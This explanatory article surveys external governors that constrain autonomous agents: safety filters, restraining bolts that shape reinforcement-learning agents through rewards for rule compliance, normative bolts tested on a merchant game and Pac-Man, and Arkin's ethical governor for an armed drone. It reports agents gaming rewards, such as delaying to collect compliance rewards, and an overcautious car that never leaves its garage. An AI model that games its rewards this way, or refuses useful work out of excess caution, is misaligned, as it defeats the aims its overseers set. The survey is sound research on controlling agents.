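# External governors for robots and other autonomous agents

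## What an external governor is

An external governor is a module that engineers add to a robot or other autonomous system to limit what it does without changing the software that runs it. The best-known example is the fictional restraining bolt from the *Star Wars* films. The official databank's entry, *Restraining Bolt*, describes it as a small cylinder that restricts a droid's actions when connected to its systems. Owners install one to hold the droid to a set of desired behaviours. The bolt works with a "caller", a handheld device that makes the droid stop what it is doing and report to its master. The bolt doesn't change the droid's programming, so the restriction lasts only while the bolt is attached. In a scene from the first film's shooting script, recounted in the University of Illinois Library's *Longer Search for R2-D2*, Luke Skywalker and the droid C-3PO are searching for R2-D2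 when C-3PO starts to blame Luke for removing R2-D2's bolt.

James Watt's "Lap" engine of 1788 was the first to have a centrifugal governor, according to the Science Museum Group's *Rotative Steam Engine by Boulton and Watt, 1788*. Two weighted arms spin with the engine's shaft. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage narrows the steam valve, so less steam reaches the cylinder and the engine slows. The device responds only to speed and acts only on the valve. The roboticist Ronald Arkin later borrowed the term "governor" for a module that checks an armed drone's attacks.

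The physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in *On Governors* (1868), defined a governor as the part of a machine that keeps its speed nearly uniform when the driving power or the resistance changes. He classed Watt's device as only a "moderator" because it reduces changes in speed without eliminating them. If P is the driving power, R the resistance and V the intended speed, and the device adds resistance equal to F times the excess speed, the machine settles at V + (P − R)/F. More power still produces more speed, though much less than it would without the device. A true governor in Maxwell's sense keeps adding resistance for as long as the machine runs too fast, which brings it back to V. A governor and its machine form one system, which can become unstable if the governing is too strong, even when each part works as designed. Maxwell reported that when the regulating power of the engineer Fleeming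 Jenkin's governor was increased far enough, the governor broke into a "dancing motion" and jerked the main shaft.

### The parts of a governor

A robot's governor has to handle a stream of decisions, rather than the single speed that Watt's device regulated. For example, a delivery robot in an office building might be under orders to stay out of the server room. Its core controller, the software that proposes its movements, may be hand-written or learned, and may be too complicated for anyone to check thoroughly. Governors for such a robot differ in what they observe, what information they hold, where they sit between decision and motor, and what they can do.

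Run-time assurance means monitoring an untrusted controller in operation and switching to a simpler backup controller when needed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) puts the governor in its standard position, between the core controller and the machine. The governor takes in the current situation and the core controller's proposed command, and outputs the command that the motors receive. It must first keep the system within its limits, and then stay as close to the proposed command as those limits allow. Most of the time, it passes the command through unchanged.

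What the governor observes may come from the robot's own sensors or from separate ones, such as a tag reader at the server-room door. Either way the information has to be current, because a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second is 1.5 metres away from where a one-second-old reading puts it. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, a governor needs, among other things, correct calculation and fresh estimates of the robot's situation, with justified bounds on their error.

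A governor mainly holds the rule and some model of how the robot moves. It needs no knowledge of parcels or deadlines, which is why Hobbs and colleagues expect it to be easier to verify than the core controller. The model can be crude, as long as it errs on the side of caution. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) require the model to cover everything the real machine might do that affects safety, and they rule out hard guarantees where no such model exists.

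Much recent work concerns the safety filter, a governor that changes a proposed command only as much as needed to keep the system safe. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides a typical safety filter into three components: a monitor that scores how much safety margin remains, a fallback policy that supplies safe actions, and an intervention mechanism that determines when and how to apply the fallback.

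### Agents, rewards and rules

An *agent* is whatever picks the actions, here the delivery robot's core controller. The *state* is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next, such as the robot's position, its speed and whether a door is open. An *action* is one of the moves available to the agent, and a *policy* is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. A policy can be a lookup table, a program or a neural network, and it often gives probabilities for the actions instead of a single choice. A *reward* is a number that the agent receives after a step, say 10 for a delivered parcel. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent starts without knowing how the world responds or what earns rewards, and improves its policy by trial and error.

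The mathematical model for this is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function giving the probability of each next state, and a function giving the reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. If the robot goes through the server room and delivers the parcel on the third step, the reward of 10 is worth 10 × 0.9², or 8.1. If it takes the corridor and delivers on the fifth step, the reward is worth 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6. A learner that is working correctly will choose the server room, because the rewards leave out the rule.

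A *specification* states precisely what behaviour the rule requires or forbids. Many researchers write specifications in *temporal logic*, which adds words about time to ordinary logic. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, use a version for runs that come to an end, built around operators like these:

- **Always** "not in the server room": the robot is outside the room at every step.
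- **Eventually** "parcel delivered": at some step, the parcel arrives.
- "Not in the server room" **until** "permission given": the robot stays out at every step before the one at which a guard gives permission.

"Until" is stricter here than in everyday English because the permission must come at some point. If the guard never answers, the run breaks the third specification even if the robot never goes near the door. The other two operators are shorthand, with "eventually p" meaning "true until p" and "always p" meaning that "not p" never happens.

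The permission rule also doesn't fit the Markov frame, because whether the robot may enter depends on whether it received permission earlier, which its position and speed don't show. A *finite automaton*, a device with a fixed number of conditions and a table of moves between them, can supply the missing memory. Three conditions are enough here: *waiting*, *permitted* and *broken*. The automaton starts in *waiting*. Permission moves it to *permitted*, and entry without permission moves it to *broken*. Once in either of these conditions, it stays there. If the robot's state includes the automaton's current condition, the process is Markov again. Every formula in De Giacomo and colleagues' logic has an automaton of this kind, though in the worst case its size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

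A governor needs more than a precise rule, because moving things take time to stop. A robot that travels at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs about 1.1 metres to stop. If it is heading straight for a forbidden room and is half a metre from the open door, it has not broken the rule yet, but it can no longer stop in time. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) makes the same point with a drone flying too fast towards an obstacle. It therefore separates the states that are not yet failures from the *safe set*, the states from which the system can still avoid failure indefinitely. Formally, a safe set contains no failure states, and some policy keeps the system inside it forever once it is there.

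Finding a safe set is easy, but finding one that lets a robot do useful work is hard. A robot that never moves will never hit anything in a building where nothing else moves, but, as Hsu and colleagues note, customers may return it. They also describe prototype driverless cars that failed to merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. An ideal governor would use the largest possible safe set and override only the actions that lead out of it. Real governors use the part of that set they can verify. Krasowski and colleagues accept that such a governor will reject some harmless actions, provided it never allows a dangerous one. The same idea applies to rules about time. The filter in *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) treats a run as failed once no later actions could satisfy the specification, and it intervenes only to keep the run from reaching that point.

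### Four ways of acting

Suppose the delivery robot has reached the junction by the server room. Its policy gives a probability of 0.6 to going in, 0.3 to taking the corridor and 0.1 to waiting.

A governor can **block** the forbidden action before the agent chooses, which Krasowski and colleagues call masking. The governor removes "go in" from the list of actions and rescales the probabilities of the rest, so the corridor now has a probability of 0.75 and waiting 0.25. Masking is difficult because the governor must work out in advance which actions are safe, and must find enough of them to leave the agent a real choice.

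The governor can also let the policy choose first and then **replace** an unsafe choice. The substitute may be a random pick from the safe actions or the output of a backup controller, which for this robot might just apply the brakes. Krasowski and colleagues regard the backup controller as the only feasible option when there is no time to work out the full list of safe actions. A plain veto also replaces the chosen action, with standing still, which is harmless in a corridor but impossible for an aeroplane in flight.

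Where commands are numbers, the governor can **correct** them slightly. Suppose the core controller steers 10 degrees left, which would take the robot through the doorway, and any heading up to 4 degrees left would miss it. The governor sends 4 degrees. It picks the safe action closest to the proposed one, which is called projection. This needs a sensible measure of distance between actions, and there may be none between "take the lift" and "wait". *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* also points out that most filters that replace or project actions intervene either fully or not at all. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) describes a gentler design. Its basic filter tracks how much room would be left if the vehicle started braking now, and when that falls below a threshold, it mixes some braking into the policy's command.

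The remaining way is to **reward or punish** the learner without overriding its actions. Suppose the governor subtracts 1 point when the robot enters the server room, on its second step. That lowers the value of the short cut from 8.1 to 7.2, which is still higher than the corridor's 6.6. A penalty of 2 lowers it to 6.3, so the learner comes to prefer the corridor. But if the building's managers then double the reward for a delivery, the learner will prefer the short cut again, by 14.4 to 13.1. Whether a penalty keeps the robot out therefore depends on the robot's other rewards. Krasowski and colleagues class such methods as soft constraints, meaning that the agent is free to do unsafe things while it learns, and nothing guarantees that it will behave safely in unfamiliar states afterwards. However, the method needs no model of the robot or its surroundings, which makes it attractive where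 mistakes do little harm.

Rewards also differ from the other methods because their effect lasts after the governor is removed. The module that gives them sits outside the agent, like any other governor, but it changes the agent's policy, and with it what the agent learns to pursue. If the module is removed after training, the robot will keep taking the corridor, whereas it would soon enter the server room if the removed governor had only blocked or replaced a finished policy's actions.

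The distinction between restricting an agent and rewarding it is less clear when a governor blocks, replaces or corrects actions while the agent is still learning. If the governor replaces the proposal "go in" with another action, but the learner's records credit "go in" with the reward that action earned, the learner has little reason to stop proposing it. One remedy is to record the action the robot took, and another is to penalize the learner for each intervention. Krasowski and colleagues compared these approaches using five learning algorithms on two standard control tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a simulated quadrotor. In these tests, every governed learner stayed safe. Replacement gave the best performance on average, and adding a penalty for each intervention improved it further.

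### What "without altering the core software" can mean

The phrase has at least three readings, and a governor can satisfy one while failing another.

On the weakest reading of "external", a governor only has to leave the agent's code unedited. A governor that works by reward meets this condition because the learning program runs as written, even though it learns a different policy. Blocking meets it less clearly. Krasowski and colleagues liken the mask to an extra layer at the end of the policy's neural network, so whoever installs it needs access to the network's output before the agent picks an action. Replacement and correction need access only to the finished command.

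A stricter reading requires the learned policy to stay the same. Replacement and correction meet this requirement if engineers add them after training. Hobbs and colleagues say one of the main attractions of run-time assurance is that the governor does not depend on how the core controller works, so it can back up a neural network or a human pilot, and engineers need not verify the governor again each time the core controller changes. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the core controller itself. An unchanged policy also keeps proposing the same actions, so a robot could repeatedly head for the server room and brake, obeying the rule but never delivering the parcel.

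The last reading concerns what the governor and the agent have to share. The people who write the rule may not have built the robot, and their sensors and descriptions of the world may have nothing in common with the robot's. The restraining bolt of De Giacomo and colleagues passes only extra rewards and a few extra signals to the learning agent, and neither side needs the other's description of the world. This coupling is very loose, but the bolt still works by changing the agent's policy.

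## A restraining bolt that works by reward

De Giacomo and colleagues at Sapienza University of Rome released the first version of their restraining bolt in July 2018. The robot and the people who wrote the rule describe the world in different terms, so the classical approach in logic-based AI would be to write down how the two descriptions relate. The Sapienza group skipped this step. Instead, the robot acts, both sets of sensors register the result, and the robot learns from the rewards which of its actions fit the rule.

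The robot's sensors give it a state *s*, while the bolt's sensors give it a set of true-or-false facts, ℓ. The bolt holds one or more temporal-logic formulas about those facts, each paired with a reward, and tracks each formula with a finite automaton. After every step, it updates the automata and sends the robot their current states, *q*, along with any reward due. The robot never receives ℓ. Its software needs one extra input for *q*, and the same input works with any bolt. The bolt's designer has to know roughly how large the robot's own rewards are to scale the bolt's rewards to match.

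### The cocktail party

The group's main example is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. It senses its own position and the locations of the people, drinks and snacks, and it earns a reward for each delivery. It can't tell guests apart and has no memory of who received what, so without a bolt it learns to take one item to any guest by the shortest path. The bolt's rule is that every guest gets exactly one drink and one snack, and that no minor gets alcohol. Checking this requires knowing each guest's identity, age and items received, which only the bolt detects. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest that a commercial face-recognition service could provide some of this information.

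Suppose there are two guests, an adult at table 1 and a fifteen-year-old at table 2. Each guest has nothing, a drink, a snack or both, which makes 16 combinations. Adding a condition called *broken* for any breach gives an automaton with 17 conditions. Training in a simulator might then go like this:

1. The automaton starts in *nobody served*. The robot takes a beer to table 1 and earns its usual delivery reward. The bolt registers a drink for an adult, the automaton moves to *adult has drink*, and the robot receives the number of the new condition.
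2. Back at the bar, the robot's own sensors show much the same scene as at the start. Without the number, its policy would have to pick the same action again, a second beer for table 1. With the number, the policy can pick something else, and the robot takes table 1 a snack.
3. The robot takes a beer to table 2. To its own sensors this is a normal delivery, but the bolt registers alcohol for a minor. The automaton moves to *broken*, the simulator ends the run, and the robot gets no reward from the bolt.
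4. In a later run, the robot takes juice and a snack to table 2 instead. The automaton reaches *everyone served*, and the bolt gives its reward.

Over many runs, the robot learns that serving juice at table 2 leads to more reward than serving beer. Nothing physically stops it from delivering the beer in step 3, and it never learns what a minor is. A reward that comes only at the end is slow to learn from, so the group's software gives part of it early, as the automaton gets closer to satisfying the rule.

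### The theorem and a gap in its proof

To keep the process Markov, De Giacomo and colleagues have the robot learn over pairs (*q*, *s*), that is, over the automata's conditions together with its own state. The reward for a step from *s* to *s*′ by action *a* is

R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + the sum of the rewards *r*ᵢ for every formula *i* that the run satisfies so far,

where R is the robot's original reward. With 17 automaton conditions, the robot has up to 17 times as many situations to learn about, but the algorithm stays the same. The group's main theorem is that this loses nothing. An optimal policy for the enlarged problem, which looks only at the present *q* and *s*, does as well as any policy that uses the whole history of *q* and *s*.

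The proof starts from the full process, including the bolt's facts ℓ, and assumes that this process is Markov. It then adds the automata, which makes the rewards Markov as well. The last step removes ℓ, since the robot can't observe it. To justify the removal, the group point out that the next automaton condition *q*′ follows from the current condition *q* and the next facts ℓ′, so that the current facts ℓ are unnecessary. They conclude that

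P(*q*′, *s*′, ℓ′ | *q*, *s*, ℓ, *a*) = P(*q*′, *s*′, ℓ′ | *q*, *s*, *a*).

This doesn't follow, because ℓ′ generally depends on ℓ, even though *q* and ℓ′ determine *q*′. For example, a guest who is fifteen before the robot moves is still fifteen afterwards, and the robot's state may not reveal the guest's age.

A small example shows that the theorem itself can fail, as well as this step. A guest arrives who is equally likely to be an adult or a minor. Minors wear a wristband, which the robot's camera picks up at the door but not at the bar. The robot earns 10 for delivering a beer and 6 for delivering a juice, and the bolt adds 10 if the drink was legal. At the bar, *q* and *s* are the same for both kinds of guest, because the robot has served nothing yet. A policy that looks only at *q* and *s* can earn 16 by always serving juice, or an average of 15 by always serving beer. A policy that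 also remembers the wristband serves beer to adults for 20 and juice to minors for 16, an average of 18. (These figures ignore discounting.) The theorem would require a policy that looks only at *q* and *s* to reach 18 too.

The theorem does hold under the added assumption that ℓ does not help predict the next *q* and the next *s* once *q*, *s* and the action are known. This is the case if *q* and *s* already reveal everything in ℓ that matters. In the group's party experiment, the guests sat at known, fixed places, so a seat could stand in for its occupant's age. A robot trained that way would serve the wrong guest if the adult and the minor swapped seats. The bolt could instead send the guest's age along with *q*, but then the robot would receive facts that the design was meant to keep separate. *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2020)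 restates the theorem without the added assumption.

### Experiments in three small worlds

The group tested the bolt on the cocktail party, on the video game Breakout, and on a simulated version of Sapientino, an educational game in which a small robot visits coloured cells on a 5 × 7 grid.

| Task and agent | Rule | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, 4 × 6 bricks, paddle moves and fires | Clear the columns from left to right | 5 minutes |
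| Breakout, 4 × 5 bricks, paddle only moves | Clear the columns from left to right | 1 hour |
| Sapientino, robot moves in four directions | Visit two cells of each of seven colours, in a set order | 3 minutes |
| Sapientino, robot drives and turns | Visit all three cells of each colour, in a set order | 1 hour |
| Cocktail party, two guests | One drink and one snack each, no alcohol for minors | 3 minutes |

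After about one minute, the party robot found a policy that satisfied the rule. In Breakout, the same bolt worked on two agents with different abilities, which learned different ways to obey it. The 2020 paper adds a Minecraft-like world, in which two kinds of agent learned ten tasks in 5 and 15 minutes.

These times are encouraging because the code was unoptimized and ran on a single thread. However, De Giacomo and colleagues chose each time limit so that the learner would always find a policy consistent with the rule, so we can't tell from the experiments how often learning fails. The worlds are also tiny. Breakout doesn't meet the assumption the theorem needs, because the ball's path depends on which bricks remain and the agent's own features cover only the paddle and the ball. The agents learned to obey the rule anyway, so a bolt may still work well even when the theorem doesn't guarantee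 an optimal policy.

Even a correct theorem would not guarantee that the robot obeys the rule, because breaking it may still bring more reward. De Giacomo and colleagues say they do not guarantee obedience either during or after training, and they contrast the bolt in this respect with shields, which block unsafe actions. One reason for the lack of a guarantee is that a bolt's author can write any rule, including one that is impossible to follow. To verify a trained policy, an engineer would first have to model how the robot's actions affect the bolt's facts, which the bolt was designed to avoid.

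Later researchers have changed where the rule comes from and how the learner is rewarded. In *Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues (2020) derive the bolt's formula from recorded runs of an expert agent, so nobody has to write it by hand. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) use a temporal logic with degrees of truth, which lets a monitor give the learner graded feedback throughout a run.

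### Why rewarding compliance causes delay

A group at TU Wien in Vienna wanted to use bolts for *norms*, which are social, legal or ethical rules that an agent ought to follow but can break. Many norms are conditional, which is a problem for a bolt that rewards compliance. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), an article by two of the group, gives the example of a car that must stop if there are pedestrians at a crossing. In logic, "if there are pedestrians, the car stops" is true whenever there are no pedestrians. A car with such a bolt would therefore collect rewards for driving around on empty roads, and might learn to delay arriving.

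Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, work through a case where no size of reward fixes this. A merchant in a simple game earns 50 points for collecting wood or ore and 100 for each item sold at a market. Each step of delay multiplies later rewards by 0.9. The norm forbids taking wood, and the bolt gives a reward *r* at every step unless the merchant is breaking the norm. The merchant is in an area with bandits and has three options:

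- **Obey.** It fights its way out, collects only ore and sells it. The trip earns *r* at each of ten steps.
- **Take the wood too.** It earns more at the market but misses one payment of *r*.
- **Stay with the bandits.** It makes 15 futile attempts to escape, earning *r* each time, and then loses 50 points when the run ends.

Obeying beats taking the wood only if *r* is above 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶, or about 103.1. Obeying beats staying with the bandits only if *r* is below 60.0, because staying brings five extra payments. No value of *r* satisfies both conditions.

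Their solution, the *normative restraining bolt*, reverses the scheme. The formula now describes a violation, and the bolt subtracts points when one happens. In the merchant's case, the penalty for taking wood must still be above 103.1. But staying with the bandits now earns nothing and ends in a loss of 50 points, so the penalty no longer has an upper limit. The idea follows the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed obligations in terms of the sanction for failing to meet them.

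An automaton that has registered a violation would normally stay in that state forever, so the group reset it after each violation to let the bolt penalize the next one. They also treated permissions as exceptions. If the merchant may take wood when it has none, the bolt gives back the 100-point penalty in that case.

### Duties that apply after a violation

Some norms, which philosophers call *contrary-to-duty obligations*, come into force only when an agent has broken another norm. Robohub's example is a driver who must keep 10 metres from the cars in front and behind. If the car behind is already closer than that, the driver should slow down to leave more room in front. A specification that joins the two duties with "and" is useless here, because once the driver has broken the first duty, the whole specification stays false whatever the driver does about the second.

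A normative restraining bolt gives each duty its own formula and penalty, so a second duty still matters after the first has been violated. Neufeld and colleagues tested this with a "pacifist" merchant, which must avoid dangerous areas and, if bandits attack it there, must hand over its goods instead of fighting. The penalties were 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for not handing over the goods. The merchant had to pass through one dangerous area on the map, where it gave up its goods as required. It then went around another, even though that meant collecting fewer resources. The bolt had to reset after the first violation, since otherwise the merchant would have had no reason to avoid a second.

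### Ranking the norms

The group found the penalties in the 2024 experiments by trial and error, which gets harder as the number of norms grows, especially when norms conflict. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) instead have a person rank the norms and an algorithm compute the penalties that enforce the ranking. MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning, where the agent learns about several goals separately.

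The ranking is strict, so the algorithm first keeps only the policies that are best for the top norm. Among those, it keeps the ones that are best for the second norm, and so on down the list, with the agent's own task last. To set the penalties, it computes every policy that would be optimal under some choice of them. It then uses linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find the smallest penalties under which the selected policy scores higher than all the others.

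In one test, the merchant's top norm was to reach the market before sunset, and its second was to avoid dangerous areas. The only way to the market led through one such area. With the second norm alone, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both norms, it crossed the first dangerous area and avoided the next, although the route through that one offered more resources. The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The lower-ranked norm has the larger penalty, so the size of a penalty doesn't measure a norm's importance. A penalty also has to outweigh whatever the agent would gain by breaking that norm.

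Neufeld and colleagues prove that an agent that learns an optimal policy under the computed penalties will minimize violations in the order of the ranking. It minimizes the *discounted* number of violations, in which later violations count for less. If each step of delay multiplies a violation's weight by 0.9, two violations seven steps from now count for 0.96, less than one violation now. An agent can therefore minimize the discounted number while breaking a norm more often than necessary, if the violations come later.

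Because the agent learns the value of its actions separately for each norm, an operator can suspend a norm without retraining the agent from scratch. In another test, the ban on taking wood had an exception that began after 15 steps. The merchant left the first tree alone, took wood from the second once the exception applied, and took no more after that. But finding the penalties takes a lot of computation, even for a small grid. The two norms in the sunset example required about two and a half hours and a machine with up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

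### The car that stays in its garage

Strict ranking has another problem, which a faster computer wouldn't solve. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) describes a driverless car whose top norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, however small, so staying in the garage satisfies this norm better than any trip does. Under a strict ranking, lower goals only break ties between policies that do equally well on the top norm, so the car never leaves the garage, no matter how much its passenger needs to travel.

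The scheme replaces the strict ranking with a weighted score. The score is the agent's performance at its task, as a share of the maximum, plus a weighted compliance figure for each norm. The compliance figure is 1 if the agent never breaks the norm and falls towards 0 with more violations. Its weight is a number *b* raised to the power of the norm's rank. Suppose *b* is 10, the car has a single norm of rank 1, and a trip has a one-in-a-million chance of a collision. Staying in the garage scores 0 + 10 × 1 = 10. Driving scores 1 + 10 × 0.999999, or just under 11, so the car drives. It would stay in the garage only if *b* were over a million. Someone still has to decide how much collision risk a trip is worth, which they do by choosing *b*.

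They find the penalties with a search program that trains agents with different values and keeps the values whose agents score best. They ran 100 trials for each set of norms and trained five agents per trial. Training an agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so a search with agents trained for that long uses roughly 2,500 core-hours. This is a lot of computing, but it works in settings where the 2025 algorithm can't run.

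### Pac-Man with norms

The 2026 experiments use neural networks, which can handle far more situations than the tables of values in the earlier work. The group tested two learning methods. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates how much future reward each action will bring, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly in small steps. The agent plays Pac-Man in a maze with 55 food pellets and two ghosts. It gets 10 points per pellet and 500 for eating them all, and loses 500 if a ghost catches it. After eating either of the two power pellets, it can eat the ghosts for 200 points each.

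The simplest norm, "vegan", forbids eating ghosts. A second norm, "hungry", requires the agent to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100, so the two conflict. When both applied, "hungry" had priority. The group trained 20 agents for each row below and tested each agent on 10,000 games.

| Norms | Method | Ghosts eaten per game | "Hungry" violations per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
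| None | DQN | 3.71 | 0.65 | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 3.64 | 0.73 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | 0.0089 | n/a | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | 0.0048 | n/a | 89% | 839 |
| Hungry and vegan | DQN | 0.09 | 0.41 | 18% | 44 |
| Hungry and vegan | PPO | 1.03 | 0.04 | 82% | 909 |

For the vegan norm alone, the bolt worked very well. The DQN agents went from eating 3.71 ghosts a game to eating about one every 112 games. Their score fell from 1,490 to 869, mostly because agents that obey the norm give up the points for eating ghosts. Those points make up 800 of the maximum 1,795, so an obedient agent can reach only about 995. The restrained agents got 87% of the points available to them, compared with 83% for the unrestrained ones, and they won more games.

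The results were very different when the two norms conflicted. The right behaviour is to eat exactly one ghost early on, which the PPO agents came close to doing. The DQN agents rarely ate a ghost, missed the deadline in 41% of games and won only 18%. From these figures, at least half of their games must have ended with no ghost eaten and fewer than 100 points scored. Such a game breaks neither norm but achieves almost nothing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DQN because the group had tuned the penalties for PPO. Still, both methods used the same formulas and penalties, so a bolt that works with one learner may fail badly with another. Anyone who changes the learning software would have to test the combination again.

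The choice of *b* also had a large effect. In a test with the "hungry" norm and a milder ban that permitted eating the blue ghost, a higher *b* reduced violations of the top norm only slightly and led to many more violations of the lower one. Neufeld and colleagues take this as evidence for softening the ranking. They also report fewer violations than with earlier methods, including a normative supervisor, which corrects the agent's choices from outside. That comparison, however, used a different maze.

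Learning directly from the game's images was harder. With the vegan norm, DQN agents that saw only images and the automaton's condition ate a ghost about once in 1,100 games. But training failed for the conflicting norms, where the penalty for missing the deadline comes long after the moves that caused it. The game also supplied the facts about which ghost the agent had eaten, so the bolt didn't have to interpret images. A bolt on a real robot would have to detect such facts with its own sensors, and if it gets them wrong, it will punish permitted actions or miss violations. *Noisy Restraining Bolt* (2021) addresses this by using classifiers to estimate the probability that each fact is true and adjusting the rewards accordingly.

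## An ethical governor for an armed drone

A restraining bolt can penalize a forbidden action, but the agent may still take it. An armed drone could then kill someone unlawfully, so Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed a governor that stops the attack. Arkin proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, according to *Ethical Robots* in Communications of the ACM. The Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* describes the aim as "an artificial conscience" for an armed robot.

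The group published the design in 2009. A later account, *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, describes the governor as largely a "bolt-on component" between the drone's existing control system and its actuators. The control system, the core controller here, combines a planner with fast reactions to sensor input. When it proposes an attack, the governor can let the command through, change it or suppress it.

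### From sensor data to permission

The governor first turns data into statements that a logic program can use. It combines the proposed attack, sensor readings, information about the target and the boundaries of the mission to produce assertions such as "target is within the kill zone" (the area where the mission's orders allow attacks) or "target is near a medical facility". It recomputes these assertions each time the core controller proposes an action and writes them to a shared store.

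It then compares the assertions with a list of constraints, which are either *prohibitions* on attacking or *obligations* to attack. Each constraint has a logical formula for the software and a plain description for the operator. For example, the prohibition on attacking cultural property has the formula "target discriminated AND target near a cultural landmark", where "discriminated" means the drone has identified the target as an enemy.

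The governor stores the constraints in two memories. The long-term memory holds prohibitions from the laws of war, which rarely change, and the design requires "two-key" permission to edit them. The short-term memory holds the rules of engagement, the military's orders about when to use force on a particular mission. These rules include prohibitions and obligations.

An attack can go ahead only if a human has authorized lethal force and accepted responsibility, and there is a military need for it. The governor then applies this rule:

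permit = D ∧ ¬F₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₘ ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ P

D means that the drone has identified the target with enough certainty. Each F is a prohibition, and all of them must be false. Each O is an obligation, and at least one must be true. P means that the attack is proportionate. If the list contains no obligations, the drone never fires, so the governor's default is to hold fire. The governor also blocks a lawful attack that nobody ordered.

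The rule guards less well against errors about the target's surroundings. If the sensors fail to identify an enemy, D is false and the drone holds fire. But if they miss a hospital, no assertion about a hospital appears, so the prohibition that should protect it doesn't apply and the drone may attack.

### The proportionality check

If the attack passes the first checks, the governor looks for a way to carry it out with acceptable harm to civilians and buildings. A human rates the target's military importance from 1 to 5, and a table sets the maximum collateral damage allowed at each level. At level 1, any expected collateral damage rules out the attack. At level 5, even high collateral damage is acceptable, so only the prohibitions protect civilians. The group made up these values for the demonstration.

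The search starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It discards release positions that would break a prohibition and picks the remaining one with the least expected harm. If that harm is above the limit, it moves to a less effective weapon and tries again. If no weapon passes, the governor suppresses the attack.

This procedure does not fully implement the principle behind it. Arkin and colleagues base the check on the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, under which an attacker must try to reduce civilian casualties as far as possible, not merely avoid intending them. But the published search stops at the first weapon that meets the limit, so it never reaches a less effective weapon that would also destroy the target and harm fewer civilians.

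### A funeral and a convoy

The group demonstrated the governor in MissionLab, its own simulator for autonomous robots. In one scenario, loosely based on a real event, the drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. In another, it finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. Both targets are inside kill zones, and the core controller proposes attacking each of them.

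| Check | Soldiers at a funeral | Convoy near a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Has the drone identified the target? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the target outside the kill zones? (prohibition) | No | No |
| Is the target near a cultural landmark? (prohibition) | Yes, the cemetery | No |
| Does an obligation apply? | Not reached | Yes, "Enemy convoys must be engaged" |
| Is there a proportionate way to attack? | Not reached | Yes, after a search |
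| Result | Attack suppressed | Attack permitted |

In the funeral case, a single prohibition that applies is enough to rule out lethal force. The governor sends a suppression message to the *lethality permitter*, the gate between the core controller and the actuators, and the drone resumes its patrol. The planner receives the constraint that caused the suppression so it can replan and inform the human commander.

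For the convoy, the search rejects release positions that would damage the hospital or the apartment building. It finds one that spares both but could kill the people in the taxi. The governor permits the attack because the target is important enough to allow limited collateral damage.

The governor treats nearness to protected property differently in the two scenarios. It forbids any attack on the soldiers near the cemetery, however precise, but forbids attacks on the convoy only if they would damage the protected building nearby. The description of the rule applied at the cemetery forbids attacks on cultural property, while its formula forbids attacks on anything near such property. Someone on the team had to choose that formula, and a different choice could have reversed the result at the funeral.

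These demonstrations show only that the governor gives the expected answer when its assertions are true. The group made the core controller attack every enemy it identified so that the governor would have attacks to stop. In a real system, Arkin would build ethical limits into the core controller too, with the governor as the last check. The group reported no error rates, so the demonstrations don't show how often the governor would permit an unlawful attack or block a lawful one.

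### How certain can the drone be?

The design relies on the drone's sensors to identify each object and estimate the certainty of each identification. The governor compares this certainty with a threshold that humans set before the mission. If the certainty is too low, the drone can't attack, though it can move to get a better view. Arkin's group acknowledged a major assumption, that a machine could tell targets apart this accurately in the confusion of war. Arkin and colleagues later wrote that such accuracy was "beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They expected machines to surpass humans eventually because of faster processing, more kinds of sensors and data from many vantage points.

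Better sensors would help, but the governor also depends on an accurate certainty figure, which varies with the share of people in the area who are combatants. Suppose a recognition system flags 95% of combatants and wrongly flags 5% of civilians. At a front line where nine in ten people are combatants, scanning 10,000 people would produce 8,550 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, so a flag would be right 99% of the time. In a town where one person in a hundred is a combatant, scanning the same number would produce 95 correct flags and 495 wrong ones, so a flag would be right only 16% of the time. A certainty figure calculated for the front line would be far too high in the town, and commanders may not know the mix of people well enough to correct it.

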